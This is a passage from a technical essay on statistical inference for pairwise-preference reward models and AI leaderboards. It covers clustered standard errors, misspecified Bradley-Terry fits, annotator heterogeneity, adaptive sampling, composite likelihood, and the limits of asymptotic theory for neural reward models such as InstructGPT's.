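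They checked the formula on a dataset of 990 questions and 18 AI judges. They estimated position effects on 594 of the questions, then fitted each judge's sensitivity on 198 others, with and without those effects. Three judges had a sensitivity of zero in one of the fits. For the other 15, the correlation between the logarithms of the observed and predicted shrinkage was 0.99. Llama-4-Scout's sensitivity rose from 0.36 to 0.67 when the fit included position effects.

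Adding position effects changed which three judges ranked lowest on three of four datasets, which matters to developers who discard judges with low sensitivity. It also changed the winner on MT-Bench from claude-v1 to GPT-4, in agreement with the human votes.

### Prompts and annotators at the same time

The choice of cluster depends on how the comparisons overlap. In PRISM, each prompt has only one annotator, so clustering by annotator also covers comparisons that share a prompt. In part of Community Alignment, many annotators judge the same prompts, and each annotator judges many prompts. Clustering by prompt or annotator alone then misses the dependence between comparisons that share only the other.

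Two-way clustering, which Colin Cameron, Jonah Gelbach and Douglas Miller proposed for any number of such groupings in 2011, combines three estimates:

J = J_prompt + J_annotator − J_both.

The first term sums the scores by prompt, the second by annotator, and the third by each combination of prompt and annotator. The third is subtracted because the first two both count every pair of comparisons that shares a prompt and an annotator, including each comparison paired with itself.

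For example, suppose 50 annotators each judge the same 200 prompts once, and the win rate is near 50%. Differences between prompts account for 30% of the variance of a judgment, differences between annotators for 10%, and the rest is specific to the single judgment. The standard error of the overall win rate then depends on which dependence the analyst counts:

| Dependence counted | Standard error, in percentage points |
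|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| Within prompts | 2.0 |
| Within annotators | 2.3 |
| Both | 3.0 |

Annotators matter more than prompts here, even though they explain less of the variance, because there are fewer of them. In *Clustering with Potential Multidimensionality* (2024), two-way clustering is justified when clusters are sampled in both dimensions. That applies to a developer who wants conclusions about new prompts and new annotators, not just those in the dataset.

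Theory justifying this practice came later, in stages. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves approximate normality for a range of nonlinear estimators and justifies the pigeonhole bootstrap, which draws prompts and annotators separately and keeps the comparisons whose prompt and annotator were both drawn. In its simulations, coverage was close to the nominal level with as few as five clusters in each dimension. Such results assumed that clusters are identically distributed. *Asymptotic Theory for Two-Way Clustering* (Yap, 2023) removes that assumption with a new central limit theorem and shows that a standard plug-in variance estimator is valid for linear regression.

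### When two-way clustering fails

The subtraction can produce a negative variance. A more serious problem arises when neither prompts nor annotators have an effect on average, but their combination does. Suppose half the annotators like long answers and half dislike them, while the first system gives the longer answer on half the prompts. Every annotator and every prompt then has an expected win rate of 50%. The first system still does well if, by chance, more than half the sampled annotators like long answers and it gives the longer answer on more than half the sampled prompts.

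*Uniform Inference for Two-Way Clustered Data* (Hounyo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a pure version of this case, where each observation is an annotator effect times a prompt effect, both with mean zero. The average of all observations is then the average annotator effect times the average prompt effect. After scaling, it is distributed as the product of two normal variables, which is not normal. In 10,000 simulated datasets, the usual two-way intervals covered the true mean 62% of the time with 25 clusters in each dimension and 60% with 100, so adding clusters did not improve coverage. When each observation was instead the sum of the two effects, coverage was 94% to 95%.

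No method can reliably estimate the distribution of the overall average in all such cases, as Konrad Menzel proved in 2021, because a shift in the effects too small to detect can change the distribution. Hounyo and colleagues avoid the problem by using a different average. They pick one observation per annotator at random, so that no two share a prompt. These observations are independent, and the ordinary standard error applies. Averaging B such selections recovers some of the lost precision, with variance

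V_B = V_all + (V_one − V_all)/B,

where V_all is the variance of the average of all observations and V_one that of a single selection. If B grows more slowly than the smaller number of clusters, the average remains approximately normal, provided that no single annotator or prompt has too much influence. With 100 clusters in each dimension, they recommend B = 4. In the product example, this gave 95.9% coverage with intervals about half as long as those from one selection, but nearly seven times as long as the invalid two-way intervals.

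Their theory assumes that every annotator judges every prompt, which is unusual for preference data. Sparse data may be safer because, as they note, Menzel also showed that the average can be approximately normal again if the dataset contains only a vanishing fraction of the possible combinations, chosen independently of the outcomes.

### Comparisons that share an item

Reward-model data usually need no separate correction for shared responses, because comparisons that share a response are already in the same prompt cluster. When items recur across prompts, as language models do on a leaderboard, they do not divide the data into separate clusters. A comparison of A with B shares an item with a comparison of B with C, which in turn shares an item with a comparison of C with D.

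Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, address the same structure in data on pairs of countries, where a new leader in one country can affect its relations with all the others. Their estimate of J multiplies the scores of every two comparisons that share at least one item and adds up the products. A shorter way to compute it is

J = Σᵢ TᵢTᵢᵀ − Σᵢⱼ TᵢⱼTᵢⱼᵀ,

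where Tᵢ is the sum of the scores of all comparisons that involve item i, Tᵢⱼ is the sum for comparisons between i and j, and the second sum counts each pair of items once. The second term corrects for double counting, because a comparison between i and j appears in both Tᵢ and Tⱼ.

The proof for linear regression assumes that the items are a random sample from a large population, that comparisons with no item in common are uncorrelated, and that all variables are bounded. It also requires the number of items to grow while the number of comparisons per pair stays fixed, so having many comparisons is not enough. In simulations with 20, 50, 100 and 150 items, run 500 times each, the estimated standard errors quickly approached the true ones as the number of items grew. Aronow and colleagues consider them reliable once there are about 50 to 100 items. Standard errors that ignored shared items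 were far too small. An appendix extends the method to logistic regression and similar models.

This method suits coefficients that all comparisons share, such as the effect of response length. It cannot give standard errors for the items' own scores. If each item has its own score, any influence that affects all of its comparisons equally is part of that score. An unpenalized Bradley-Terry fit makes each item's expected wins equal its observed wins, so the formula gives exactly zero for the item's own entry in J.

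### When the set of items grows

Cattelan noted a gap in the theory for contests among a growing number of animals, and results since 2012 fill part of it. The dyadic formula gives consistent standard errors for shared regression coefficients as the number of items grows. Graham (2020), in *Sparse network asymptotics for logistic regression*, also proves approximate normality for a composite likelihood when both sides of a crossed dataset grow. Graham considers many consumers who each decide whether to buy each of many products. Decisions that share a consumer or a product are dependent, for instance because a book is popular for unobserved reasons. The composite likelihood multiplies the logistic probabilities of the individual decisions.

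Graham lets the average number of purchases per consumer stay bounded while the number of products grows. Noise specific to single decisions then matters as much as noise from shared consumers and products, whereas in dense data it becomes negligible. A variance estimate that includes all of these terms is valid whether the dependence is strong, weak or absent. The result does not transfer directly to paired comparisons, because Graham's data are sparse in that purchases are rare, while in preference data wins are common but comparisons are few.

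These results apply when the number of coefficients is fixed. They help with part of Cattelan's model, in which an animal with traits xᵢ beats one with traits xⱼ with probability Φ((xᵢ − xⱼ)·β/√(1 + 2σ²)), where σ² is the variance of the unobserved part of an animal's strength. An independence likelihood can therefore estimate β/√(1 + 2σ²), and dyadic clustering can give its standard error. Estimating σ² separately requires joint probabilities of two contests, and neither the dyadic formula nor Graham's theorem covers that pairwise likelihood estimate. Fang and colleagues review theorems for models in which each item has its own score and the number of items grows, but these mostly assume independent comparisons.

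### What public leaderboards do

On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, a user asks a question, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one, as *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes. The platform has changed how it computes intervals for its ratings several times. At first it shuffled the votes 1,000 times and recomputed the ratings, which depended on vote order. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that the resulting intervals were too wide because they reflected the instability of those ratings. The platform then fitted the Bradley-Terry model to bootstrap samples.

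LMArena had already replaced the bootstrap with a closed-form formula, mainly for speed, when it published Arena-Rank, the software behind its leaderboards. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still names Arena-Rank as the open-source version of its ranking method. The example published with the software uses only the two models' names and the winner of each vote. Without user or prompt identifiers, no formula can account for dependence between votes by the same person. Users supply their own prompts, so repeated voting by the same users is probably a larger concern than shared prompts.

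LMArena introduced its current ranking method in November 2025. The leaderboard shows each model's rank alongside a rank spread, which is calculated from all models' confidence intervals. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals have an upper end above its own lower end. If three models have intervals of 1450–1470, 1460–1480 and 1475–1490, the first has a rank spread of 2 to 3.

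Requiring two models' 95% intervals not to overlap is a cautious test of whether they differ, provided the models were chosen in advance. If their estimates are independent and equally precise, the scores must differ by 3.92 standard errors, whereas a direct test at the 5% level requires only 2.77. The overlap rule would therefore keep its error rate within 5% even if the true variances were twice the estimated ones. But a leaderboard makes many comparisons at once. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) finds that bootstrap rank intervals are usually narrower than intervals that limit the chance of even one error, but miss their nominal coverage in most simulated settings.

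Many smaller leaderboards still resample individual votes or matches. *What Wins a Vote* (2026) draws 1,000 bootstrap samples of votes from Compar:IA, a French public arena. *SWE-Duel* (2026) does the same with matches between coding agents. Even without allowing for clustering, it cannot distinguish any two adjacent agents in its ranking at the 95% level, and its top agent could rank anywhere from first to fifth.

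*SciArena* (2025) duplicates every vote so that it can count each tie once as a win and once as a loss, and uses 100 bootstrap samples. Resampling the duplicated rows would treat each vote as two independent ones and roughly halve the variance. Resampling the original votes and then duplicating them avoids this problem.

*GraphForge* (2026) uses two kinds of bootstrap for AI agents that compete on the same tasks. For its main table, it resamples outcomes separately for each pair of agents, which loses any dependence between pairs that share a task. For another table, it resamples whole tasks across three comparisons at once, which is equivalent to clustering by prompt.

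Even a correct standard error describes only the effect of drawing votes at random. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) looks for the votes with the most influence on a ranking. In a Chatbot Arena dataset, removing 29 of 57,477 human votes changed which model came first, even when the ranking treated models with overlapping bootstrap intervals as tied.

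## When does the estimate settle on the wrong reward?

The variance formulas so far describe how an estimate scatters around the value it converges to. That value is the true reward only if the model gives the right win probability for each single comparison. If the model gets these probabilities wrong, the estimate still converges, but to the wrong value, and the sandwich variance still correctly describes its scatter around that value.

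### The pseudo-true value

Statisticians call this limit the pseudo-true value. It is the parameter value that brings the model's probabilities closest to the actual ones, as measured by the composite Kullback-Leibler divergence. Varin and colleagues define this as a weighted sum of the ordinary Kullback-Leibler divergences of the pieces. For single comparisons it is

D(u) = Σ sᵢⱼ [pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ) + (1 − pᵢⱼ) log((1 − pᵢⱼ)/(1 − qᵢⱼ))],

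where pᵢⱼ is the actual probability that i beats j, qᵢⱼ = σ(uᵢ − uⱼ) is the model's probability, and sᵢⱼ is the share of comparisons that are between i and j. The bracket is zero when the two probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that ordinary Bradley-Terry training minimizes this divergence whatever process produced the data.

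If some Bradley-Terry model matches every pᵢⱼ, the minimum is zero and the shares do not matter. Otherwise the fit balances errors on some pairs against errors on others. The shares determine that balance, so the limit depends on which pairs the developer collected. It also depends on the kind of composite likelihood, because different pieces have different divergences. *A composite likelihood ratio approach to the analysis of correlated binary data* distinguishes the "object of inference", which the estimate converges to, from the "object of interest", which the analyst wants to know.

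At the pseudo-true value, the composite score still has mean zero over the whole dataset, so the proof of approximate normality works with H and J evaluated there. A 95% interval then covers the pseudo-true value about 95% of the time, but it covers the true value less often as the dataset grows, as happened in the simulation where the fitted model ignored position bias.

### Annotators who judge more or less sharply

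Suppose A, B and C have utilities 2, 1 and 0. Each annotator follows a Bradley-Terry model in which a personal slope multiplies the utility differences. The slope is 0.5 for half of the annotators and 3 for the other half. When comparing A with B or B with C, annotators with slope 0.5 pick the better item 62% of the time and those with slope 3 pick it 95% of the time, so the pooled win rate is 78.8%. For A against C, the rates are 73% and 99.8%, and the pooled rate is 86.4%.

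No Bradley-Terry model fits these pooled rates. The log-odds are 1.31 for neighbors, so they would have to be 2.62 for A against C, but they are only 1.85. The sharper annotators are already almost always right about neighbors, so widening the gap can hardly raise their win rate. With unlimited data, the fit depends on the pairs as follows:

| Pairs compared | Fitted gap, A − B | Fitted gap, B − C | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C |
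|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbors only | 1.31 | 1.31 | 78.8% | 78.8% | 93.2% |
| All pairs equally | 1.10 | 1.10 | 75.1% | 75.1% | 90.1% |
| C with each of the others | 0.54 | 1.31 | 63.2% | 78.8% | 86.4% |
| Actual win rates | | | 78.8% | 78.8% | 86.4% |

The first and third designs reproduce every observed win rate and go wrong only on the omitted pair, so their data would not reveal the error. In the third design, B appears much closer to A than to C, although the utilities are equally spaced. None of the designs recovers the average annotator's gap of 1.75.

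H and J also differ when the model is wrong, even if the comparisons are independent. If the developer compares all pairs equally often and uses a different annotator for every comparison, the variance of the fitted gap is still 11% larger than the usual formula gives. The fitted win rates are too low for neighbors and too high for A against C, and these errors add to the squared scores.

In their review of learning from human feedback, Liu and colleagues describe slopes like these as a common way to model differences between annotators. Fitting them requires annotator identities and several comparisons per person. Liu and colleagues also note that one number per annotator, fixed across all contexts, cannot describe someone who judges code consistently and poetry almost at random.

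### Annotators who want different things

All the designs in the table rank A, B and C correctly, but the ranking itself can change when annotators disagree about which response is better. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that if the developer samples all pairs equally often and each item has its own score, the fitted rewards rank the items by Borda count, which is an item's average probability of beating the others.

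The fit matches each item's expected number of wins to its actual number. An item with a higher fitted score has a better chance of beating each opponent, so it must have more wins.

Suppose 55% of annotators rank A > B > C and 45% rank B > C > A. A beats each of the others 55% of the time. B beats A only 45% of the time but always beats C, so its average win rate is 72.5%. B therefore gets the highest reward, although most annotators prefer A to B. If the dataset contained only A and B, A would get the higher reward, so adding C, which no annotator ranks first, reverses their order.

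Annotators can exploit this by misreporting their preferences. If the 55% who prefer A falsely report A > C > B, B's average falls to 45% and A gets the highest reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive, which is familiar from voting theory.

The Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. If 80% of customers always vote against including this information and 20% always vote for it, including it lowers the reward by log 4, or about 1.39. The difference would be the same even if the information slightly annoyed the majority and was decisive for the minority. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooled comparisons yield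 a score that reflects the sampling scheme, the label model and the loss, rather than a neutral "human preference".

### When every majority is right and the ranking is wrong

Even annotators who agree on what is better can produce a wrong ranking if some differences are harder to notice than others. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are about equally good from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, as with a subtle factual error. Both give win rates near 50%, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns the responses similar rewards in either case.

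In Xing's example, A, B and C have true rewards 2, 1 and 0, but annotators notice the difference between B and C much more easily than the other differences. In one version, A beats B and C 60% of the time each, and B beats C 88% of the time, so the majority is right on every pair. With equal sampling, however, the fitted rewards are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B ranks first because its one lopsided win counts for more than A's two narrow ones. This matches the Borda count, since B wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%. If the developer compares A with B 1.5 times as often as each of the other pairs, A ranks first.

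*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a related example with four responses in two groups, where the average log-odds favor the first group but the fitted rewards favor the second. One response in the first group beats one in the second 98% of the time, which contributes log-odds of 3.9 to the average. The Bradley-Terry fit depends on win rates, which cannot exceed 100% however large the log-odds are.

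Xing also gives an exact test of whether any reward can reproduce a set of win rates. The log-odds must sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. For the annotators with different slopes, the loop from A to B to C and back to A gives 1.31 + 1.31 − 1.85 = 0.77, so no reward fits. With about 140 independent comparisons of each pair, this sum would be twice its standard error. Xing applied the idea to human votes from Chatbot Arena and found loops whose sums differ from zero by more than sampling noise would explain. The test suits a leaderboard, where the same models are compared repeatedly, but most reward-model datasets contain too few judgments of any one pair of responses to use it.

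A reward can pass the test and still be wrong. If annotators like concise answers more than they should, each response's score includes a bonus for brevity, and the loops still sum to zero. Xing proves that win rates alone cannot separate the true reward from such biases and from differences in attention, because for any proposed rewards, some combination of biases and attention differences reproduces the data. More comparisons of the same kind, a larger network or a Bayesian prior cannot resolve this without further assumptions.

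### Preferences that go in circles

Some preferences have no consistent order. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that cycles can arise when different attributes decide different comparisons. Pooling annotators can also create cycles, even if each annotator is consistent. If a third of annotators rank A > B > C, a third B > C > A and a third C > A > B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each for two-thirds of annotators.

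Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If a developer compares all three pairs equally often, the fitted rewards are equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair. Without any comparisons of C with A, the fitted rewards for A, B and C are 1.69, 0.85 and 0, and the model predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, although the actual rate is 30%.

Checking for cycles is not enough to justify the model. Fang and colleagues describe a stronger property that every Bradley-Terry model has. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, then A's win rate against C must be at least as high as the larger of those two rates. The win rates from the annotators with different slopes satisfy this condition, since 86.4% exceeds 78.8%, but no Bradley-Terry model fits them. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the model having too few free parameters, since n items have n(n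 − 1)/2 win rates and a Bradley-Terry model has only n − 1 parameters to fit them.

Pukdee and colleagues give a condition under which the model is exactly right. It holds if, for each prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response come from two separate distributions, p₊ and p₋, and are drawn independently. The odds that y rather than y′ is the chosen one are then

p₊(y)p₋(y′) / [p₊(y′)p₋(y)],

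which is a ratio of one quantity for y to the same quantity for y′. The reward is log[p₊(y)/p₋(y)]. A developer who generates good and bad responses with two separate systems can satisfy this condition by design. A developer who makes the good response by editing the bad one violates it. The violation is a warning and not a proof of failure, because dependent pairs can still have Bradley-Terry win rates.

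They also tested the convergence by training small neural networks on two artificial datasets. One contains preferences that no reward can represent and the other follows the Bradley-Terry model, but both have the same pseudo-true reward.

| | Error in reward, 128 comparisons | Error in reward, 131,072 comparisons | Error in win probability, 128 comparisons | Error in win probability, 131,072 comparisons |
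|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry data | 0.24 | 0.10 | 6.9 points | 2.8 points |
| Other data | 0.25 | 0.07 | 10.2 points | 6.6 points |

The networks approached the same reward in both cases. On the second dataset, that reward predicts individual comparisons poorly, and most of the remaining error comes from the model, so more data would not remove it.

### Pairs chosen because of earlier answers

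Developers often choose the next comparison based on earlier ones, to avoid paying for judgments with a predictable result. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) studies ways to do this, since the classical Bradley-Terry model doesn't specify which pair to compare next. According to Fang and colleagues, most of the theory assumes that the choice of pairs is unrelated to the items' strengths, but in real data the two may be linked.

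Choosing pairs adaptively does not bias the large-sample limit if the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the outcomes are independent given the rewards. Whichever pair is chosen next, its outcome then has the probability given by the model, so the slope of its log-likelihood at the true rewards has mean zero. This argument fails if either condition is false.

If the model is wrong, adaptive choice of pairs changes the shares sᵢⱼ, which moves the pseudo-true value. A method that favors close contests will mostly compare neighbors. With the two groups of annotators above, it would move the fitted gap from 1.10 toward 1.31.

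If the outcomes are dependent, earlier answers help predict later ones, and the independence likelihood uses the wrong probability for the comparisons the developer adds. Suppose two systems are equally good overall, and votes on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3. The developer collects one vote per prompt and asks for a second vote whenever the first favors system A. The first votes split evenly, but the second votes favor A 65% of the time because they come from prompts that tend to suit A. A gets 55% of all votes, compared with 50% if the votes were uncorrelated, and collecting more prompts does not reduce the difference.

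A more common rule, which causes less bias, is to ask for a third vote when the first two disagree. If A's true win rate is 60%, the correlation is again 0.3 and win rates vary between prompts according to a beta distribution, A wins only 55% of the tie-breaking votes, which lowers its overall share to 59.3%. Using only the votes that the developer would have collected regardless of earlier results removes the bias in both examples.

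Dependence does not bias the score if the design is fixed in advance, but it can if the design reacts to the answers. Clustering by prompt does not remove this bias.

### Rankings that annotators report only in part

Whether a comparison is missing can also depend on where the items placed in the ranking. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso, 2017) studies annotators who rank all the items but reveal only those in certain places. In its example, three items have Plackett-Luce weights of 14, 5 and 1, and each annotator names only a first and a second choice.

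| Pair | Win rate in complete rankings | Win rate in reported pairs | Share of reported pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First item against second | 73.7% | 71.4% | 82% |
| First item against third | 93.3% | 76.0% | 15% |
| Second item against third | 83.3% | 55.9% | 3% |

The third item looks much better than it is, because a comparison involving it appears only when it has beaten one of the others. The same kind of selection makes some ways of splitting rankings inconsistent, but here the annotators do the selecting and the developer may not know it.

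The reported win rates fit a Bradley-Terry model perfectly, with weights of 3.2, 1.3 and 1, so no test of fit on the reported pairs could detect the error. Let W be the total weight of all items. The probability of naming i first and j second is (wᵢ/W) × wⱼ/(W − wᵢ). Dividing by the probability of the opposite order gives (W − wⱼ)/(W − wᵢ), which is the odds under a Bradley-Terry model where each item has weight 1/(W − wᵢ). This weight rises with wᵢ, so the items stay in the correct order, but the gaps between them shrink, and they shrink further as the list gets longer.

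Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues prove a more general result for the Plackett-Luce model. If the choice of which places annotators reveal does not depend on which items occupy them, the better item of each pair wins more than half of the pair's reported comparisons. Methods that use only these majorities therefore recover the correct ranking. They had no general proof for the Bradley-Terry fit, though it did slightly better than the other methods in their simulations with Plackett-Luce data. It did visibly worse when the rankings came from a different model.

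Outside the Plackett-Luce model, even the majority in the reported comparisons can favor the wrong item. Suppose 80% of people rank A > B > C, 10% rank B > C > A and 10% rank C > B > A, and each person reports only the comparison between their second and third choices. A is then reported only by people who rank it last, so it loses every reported comparison that includes it, even though 80% of people rank it first.

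### Is composite likelihood more robust than full likelihood?

Statisticians often recommend composite likelihood because it needs fewer assumptions. Xu and Reid (2011) formalize this argument in *On the robustness of maximum composite likelihood estimate*. If the probabilities of the pieces are correct, the estimate converges to the true value even when the rest of the joint model is wrong. The full maximum likelihood estimate uses the whole joint model, so it lacks this guarantee.

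Reid illustrates the difference with three variables, where the third depends on the product of the first two. A joint normal distribution cannot represent this product, so the full likelihood based on it estimates the product's coefficient as zero. A composite likelihood that uses only the conditional distribution of the third variable, given the first two, estimates the coefficient correctly.

For comparisons, this protection covers fatigue, shared prompts, repeated answers and anything else that links judgments without changing their individual win probabilities. The independence likelihood must still specify those probabilities correctly, as a full likelihood must. Pooled slopes, hidden differences and cycles all make the modelled probabilities wrong.

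Composite likelihood can be less robust than full likelihood, even though the joint model must be wrong whenever one of its pieces is. *A Caveat on the Robustness of Composite Likelihood Estimators* (Ogden, 2016) shows this for clusters of observations that share a random effect, much as votes on one prompt share its peculiarities. The analyst assumes that the effects are normally distributed, but they are actually skewed. As clusters get larger, each cluster's effect can be estimated more accurately, so the assumed distribution stops mattering to the full likelihood, and its estimates of the regression coefficients converge to the truth. A pairwise likelihood uses only two observations at a time, so its estimates converge to the values that full maximum likelihood would give with clusters of two, however large the clusters really are.

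In Ogden's numerical example with yes-or-no outcomes, the error was mainly in the intercept. The estimated effect of the explanatory variable was within 1% of its true value, so the error may matter little in practice when the goal is to estimate a feature's effect.

Using the independence likelihood could do more harm when annotators have different slopes. If each annotator makes many comparisons, a full likelihood with a slope for each person can estimate those slopes and recover equally spaced utilities, even if it assumes the wrong distribution of slopes. Estimates from the independence likelihood with a single slope still converge to the limits in the table above. Similarly, a full likelihood with a correct model of prompt effects would remain consistent when the developer asks for a second vote after A wins, because it would give that vote a 65% chance of favoring A instead of 50%.

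Pairwise likelihood has a further weakness if clusters differ in ways the model ignores. An annotator with 10 comparisons contributes 45 pairs of comparisons, and one with 100 contributes 4,950. Without weights, the second annotator has 110 times the first's influence instead of 10 times, and the pseudo-true value moves toward the preferences of the annotators who made the most comparisons.

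## Do the results hold for neural reward models?

The normality theorem assumes that the model has a fixed number of parameters, that the data identify all of them, and that the estimate maximizes the composite likelihood. A fine-tuned language model meets none of these conditions. Its composite score still has mean zero at any parameter values that give the right win probabilities, because the proof of that result uses only the probabilities of single comparisons. But most of what an analyst can prove about such a model concerns its rewards and predictions rather than its parameters.

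### Which conditions fail

Suppose a tiny network has two weights, a and b, and the reward difference for every comparison is the product ab. The weights a = 1 and b = 1 fit exactly as well as a = 2 and b = 1/2, because the likelihood depends only on ab. H is therefore singular, meaning it has no inverse, and the sandwich formula gives no variance for a or b. The product is still easy to estimate. If it is 1 and there are 400 independent comparisons, its standard error is 0.11.

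Large networks have many such redundancies. For example, some use units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it does not change the network's output.

Errors in the fitted rewards, like those in the parameters, can be non-normal even with unlimited data. Suppose the reward includes a term a·tanh(bx) and the true value of a is zero. The weight b then has no effect on the true reward, so fitting sets b to whichever value best matches the noise, and the error in the fitted reward is not normal. A network with billions of weights probably contains many nearly superfluous units.

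Neural reward models are also far from the theorem's limit, in which the number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters and 33,207 training prompts. Even if every ranking had contained nine responses, there would have been 1.2 million comparisons, or about 5,000 parameters per comparison. If every prompt is treated as a separate cluster, the estimated variance is still zero in almost every direction of the parameter space, the same problem as with 115 annotators and 4,096 weights.

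Finally, the proof assumes that the score is zero at the estimate, but developers usually stop training before the score reaches zero. With 100 independent judgments and a true reward difference of 0.85, the maximum likelihood estimate has a standard error of 0.22. If training starts at zero and always stops after 80% of the distance to the maximum likelihood estimate, the resulting estimate averages 0.68 with a standard error of 0.17. A nominal 95% interval built from this estimate and its standard error contains the true value 84% of the time. With 400 judgments and the same stopping rule, coverage drops to 51%, because the standard error halves but the bias stays the same. A penalty on large weights has a similar effect. Developers accept the bias because either method can improve predictions when the data barely determine many of the weights.

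### Why InstructGPT kept each prompt's pairs together

InstructGPT's reward model overfitted within a single pass when the researchers shuffled together the pairs from all their rankings of four to nine responses. Their explanation is that each of K responses appears in K − 1 pairs and can therefore contribute to K − 1 separate updates, up to eight in a ranking of nine. Even without shuffling, the model tended to overfit after one pass over the data, and shuffling made a single pass equivalent to several passes over the responses.

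They then put all the pairs from a prompt into a single batch element, so the network computes each response's reward once and uses it in all of that response's comparisons within the same update. The overfitting stopped, and validation accuracy and log-loss improved considerably. The validation set contained no prompts from customers in the training set. A random split of the pairs would have put pairs from the same ranking on both sides and could have hidden the overfitting.

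This result supports counting rankings, not pairs, as the units of data. It is consistent with the earlier calculation that the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine equally good responses give the precision of about 11 independent comparisons. But it does not measure the effective sample size, since the model would probably have overfitted whether the 36 pairs were equivalent to 5 independent comparisons or 20.

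InstructGPT's comparison also does not measure asymptotic variance. H and J do not depend on the order in which training visits the pairs, so if both procedures give the pairs the same weights, they have the same composite likelihood with the same peak and differ in how they approach it. If the learning rate and batch size were the same, a shuffled pass took between 6 and 36 times as many steps, depending on the length of the rankings, so a shorter shuffled run might also have avoided overfitting. The formula of Alfonzetti and colleagues favors scattered pairs when comparisons are positively correlated, but it measures random noise around the peak, whereas InstructGPT's reward model got worse because it moved too close to the peak.

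Longer rankings do provide more information for each response a labeler reads. Under the Plackett-Luce model with equally good responses, a single pair provides 0.5 independent comparisons per response read, a ranking of four provides 0.9, and a ranking of nine provides 1.2. But all the information in a ranking concerns one prompt, and a reward model has to work on new prompts. The best balance between more prompts and more responses per prompt depends on how much the reward function varies between prompts, which these figures don't account for.

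### Comparing losses

Both of InstructGPT's procedures used a pairwise loss, so comparing them doesn't show whether a loss for whole rankings would do better. If the features are fixed and the responses are equally good, the efficiencies calculated earlier imply that switching to the full Plackett-Luce likelihood would help about as much as collecting 6% more rankings of four or 14% more rankings of nine. Variation between training runs could easily hide an improvement that small. Zhu and colleagues found the predicted advantage in a small experiment, but they used a linear reward with three features.

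Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, compare the Bradley-Terry loss with a simpler classification loss. They train a classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, without showing it the other response, and use the classifier's log-odds as the reward. Each comparison becomes two data points, one win and one loss. In experiments totaling more than 12,000 training runs, with six language models and two datasets, they find the classifier an effective alternative to the Bradley-Terry model.

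Composite likelihood theory helps explain why the classifier can work, and when it may not. Suppose the two responses are nearly equal in quality, and the reward depends on one feature with mean zero and a correlation of r between responses to the same prompt. The classifier's weight then converges to 1 − r times the true weight. Its standard error shrinks by the same factor, so the method loses no precision relative to the size of the weight. But with several features that are uncorrelated with each other, the shrinkage can be uneven. A feature with r = 0 keeps its full weight, while one with r = 0.8 keeps only a fifth, and this can change which of two responses gets the higher reward.

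Comparing responses to different prompts makes r zero and removes this distortion. Sun and colleagues recommend such comparisons for another reason. The rewards tend to be further apart, so annotators pick the better response more often. In their example with normally distributed rewards, annotators are right 67.5% of the time when both responses answer the same prompt. If prompts account for half of the total variance in rewards, pairing responses at random across prompts raises this to 72.5%. But each comparison across prompts involves two prompts, so the prompts no longer form separate clusters, and the standard errors require the dyadic formula with prompts as the items.

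### Fixed features and a linear last layer

The closest substitute for the original theorem applies when only the last layer's weights are fitted and the rest of the network is fixed. The reward is then θ·φ, where θ is the vector of those weights and φ is the vector of features from the fixed layers. Zhu and colleagues analyzed this model, and asymptotic normal theory applies to it if there are few features relative to the number of clusters.

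Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, extend this model to annotators who judge more or less sharply. An annotator with characteristics x, such as age or education, prefers response A to response B with probability

σ(s(x) · θ·[φ(A) − φ(B)]), where s(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ·ψ(x).

The functions ψ₀ and ψ are known, and the analyst estimates θ and γ. A negative s(x) describes someone who tends to pick the worse response. The function ψ₀ must not be zero everywhere. If it were, the analyst could double γ and halve θ without changing any probability, as with the weights a and b above.

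The likelihood has no single peak in θ and γ together, but it is concave in each when the other is fixed, so the algorithm alternates between small steps in θ and small steps in γ. After T rounds with n comparisons, the squared error is with high probability at most of order

ρᵀ + 1/n, for some ρ < 1,

where ρᵀ means ρ to the power T. The first term comes from stopping early and the second from limited data. If T grows fast enough relative to log n, the first term becomes negligible and the estimates are approximately normal, with the same variance as maximum likelihood. The variance of θ is then the inverse of

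I_θθ − I_θγ I_γγ⁻¹ I_γθ,

divided by n. Here the I terms are blocks of the Fisher information matrix, and the subtracted part is the information lost by having to estimate γ.

The theorem assumes that the model is correct, the features are bounded and fixed in number, the algorithm starts near the true values, θ and γ interact only weakly, and the training comparisons are independent. The theory does cover scoring several responses to one prompt after training. If training comparisons share prompts or annotators, a clustered sandwich variance should replace the inverse Fisher information, but the proof does not cover that variance.

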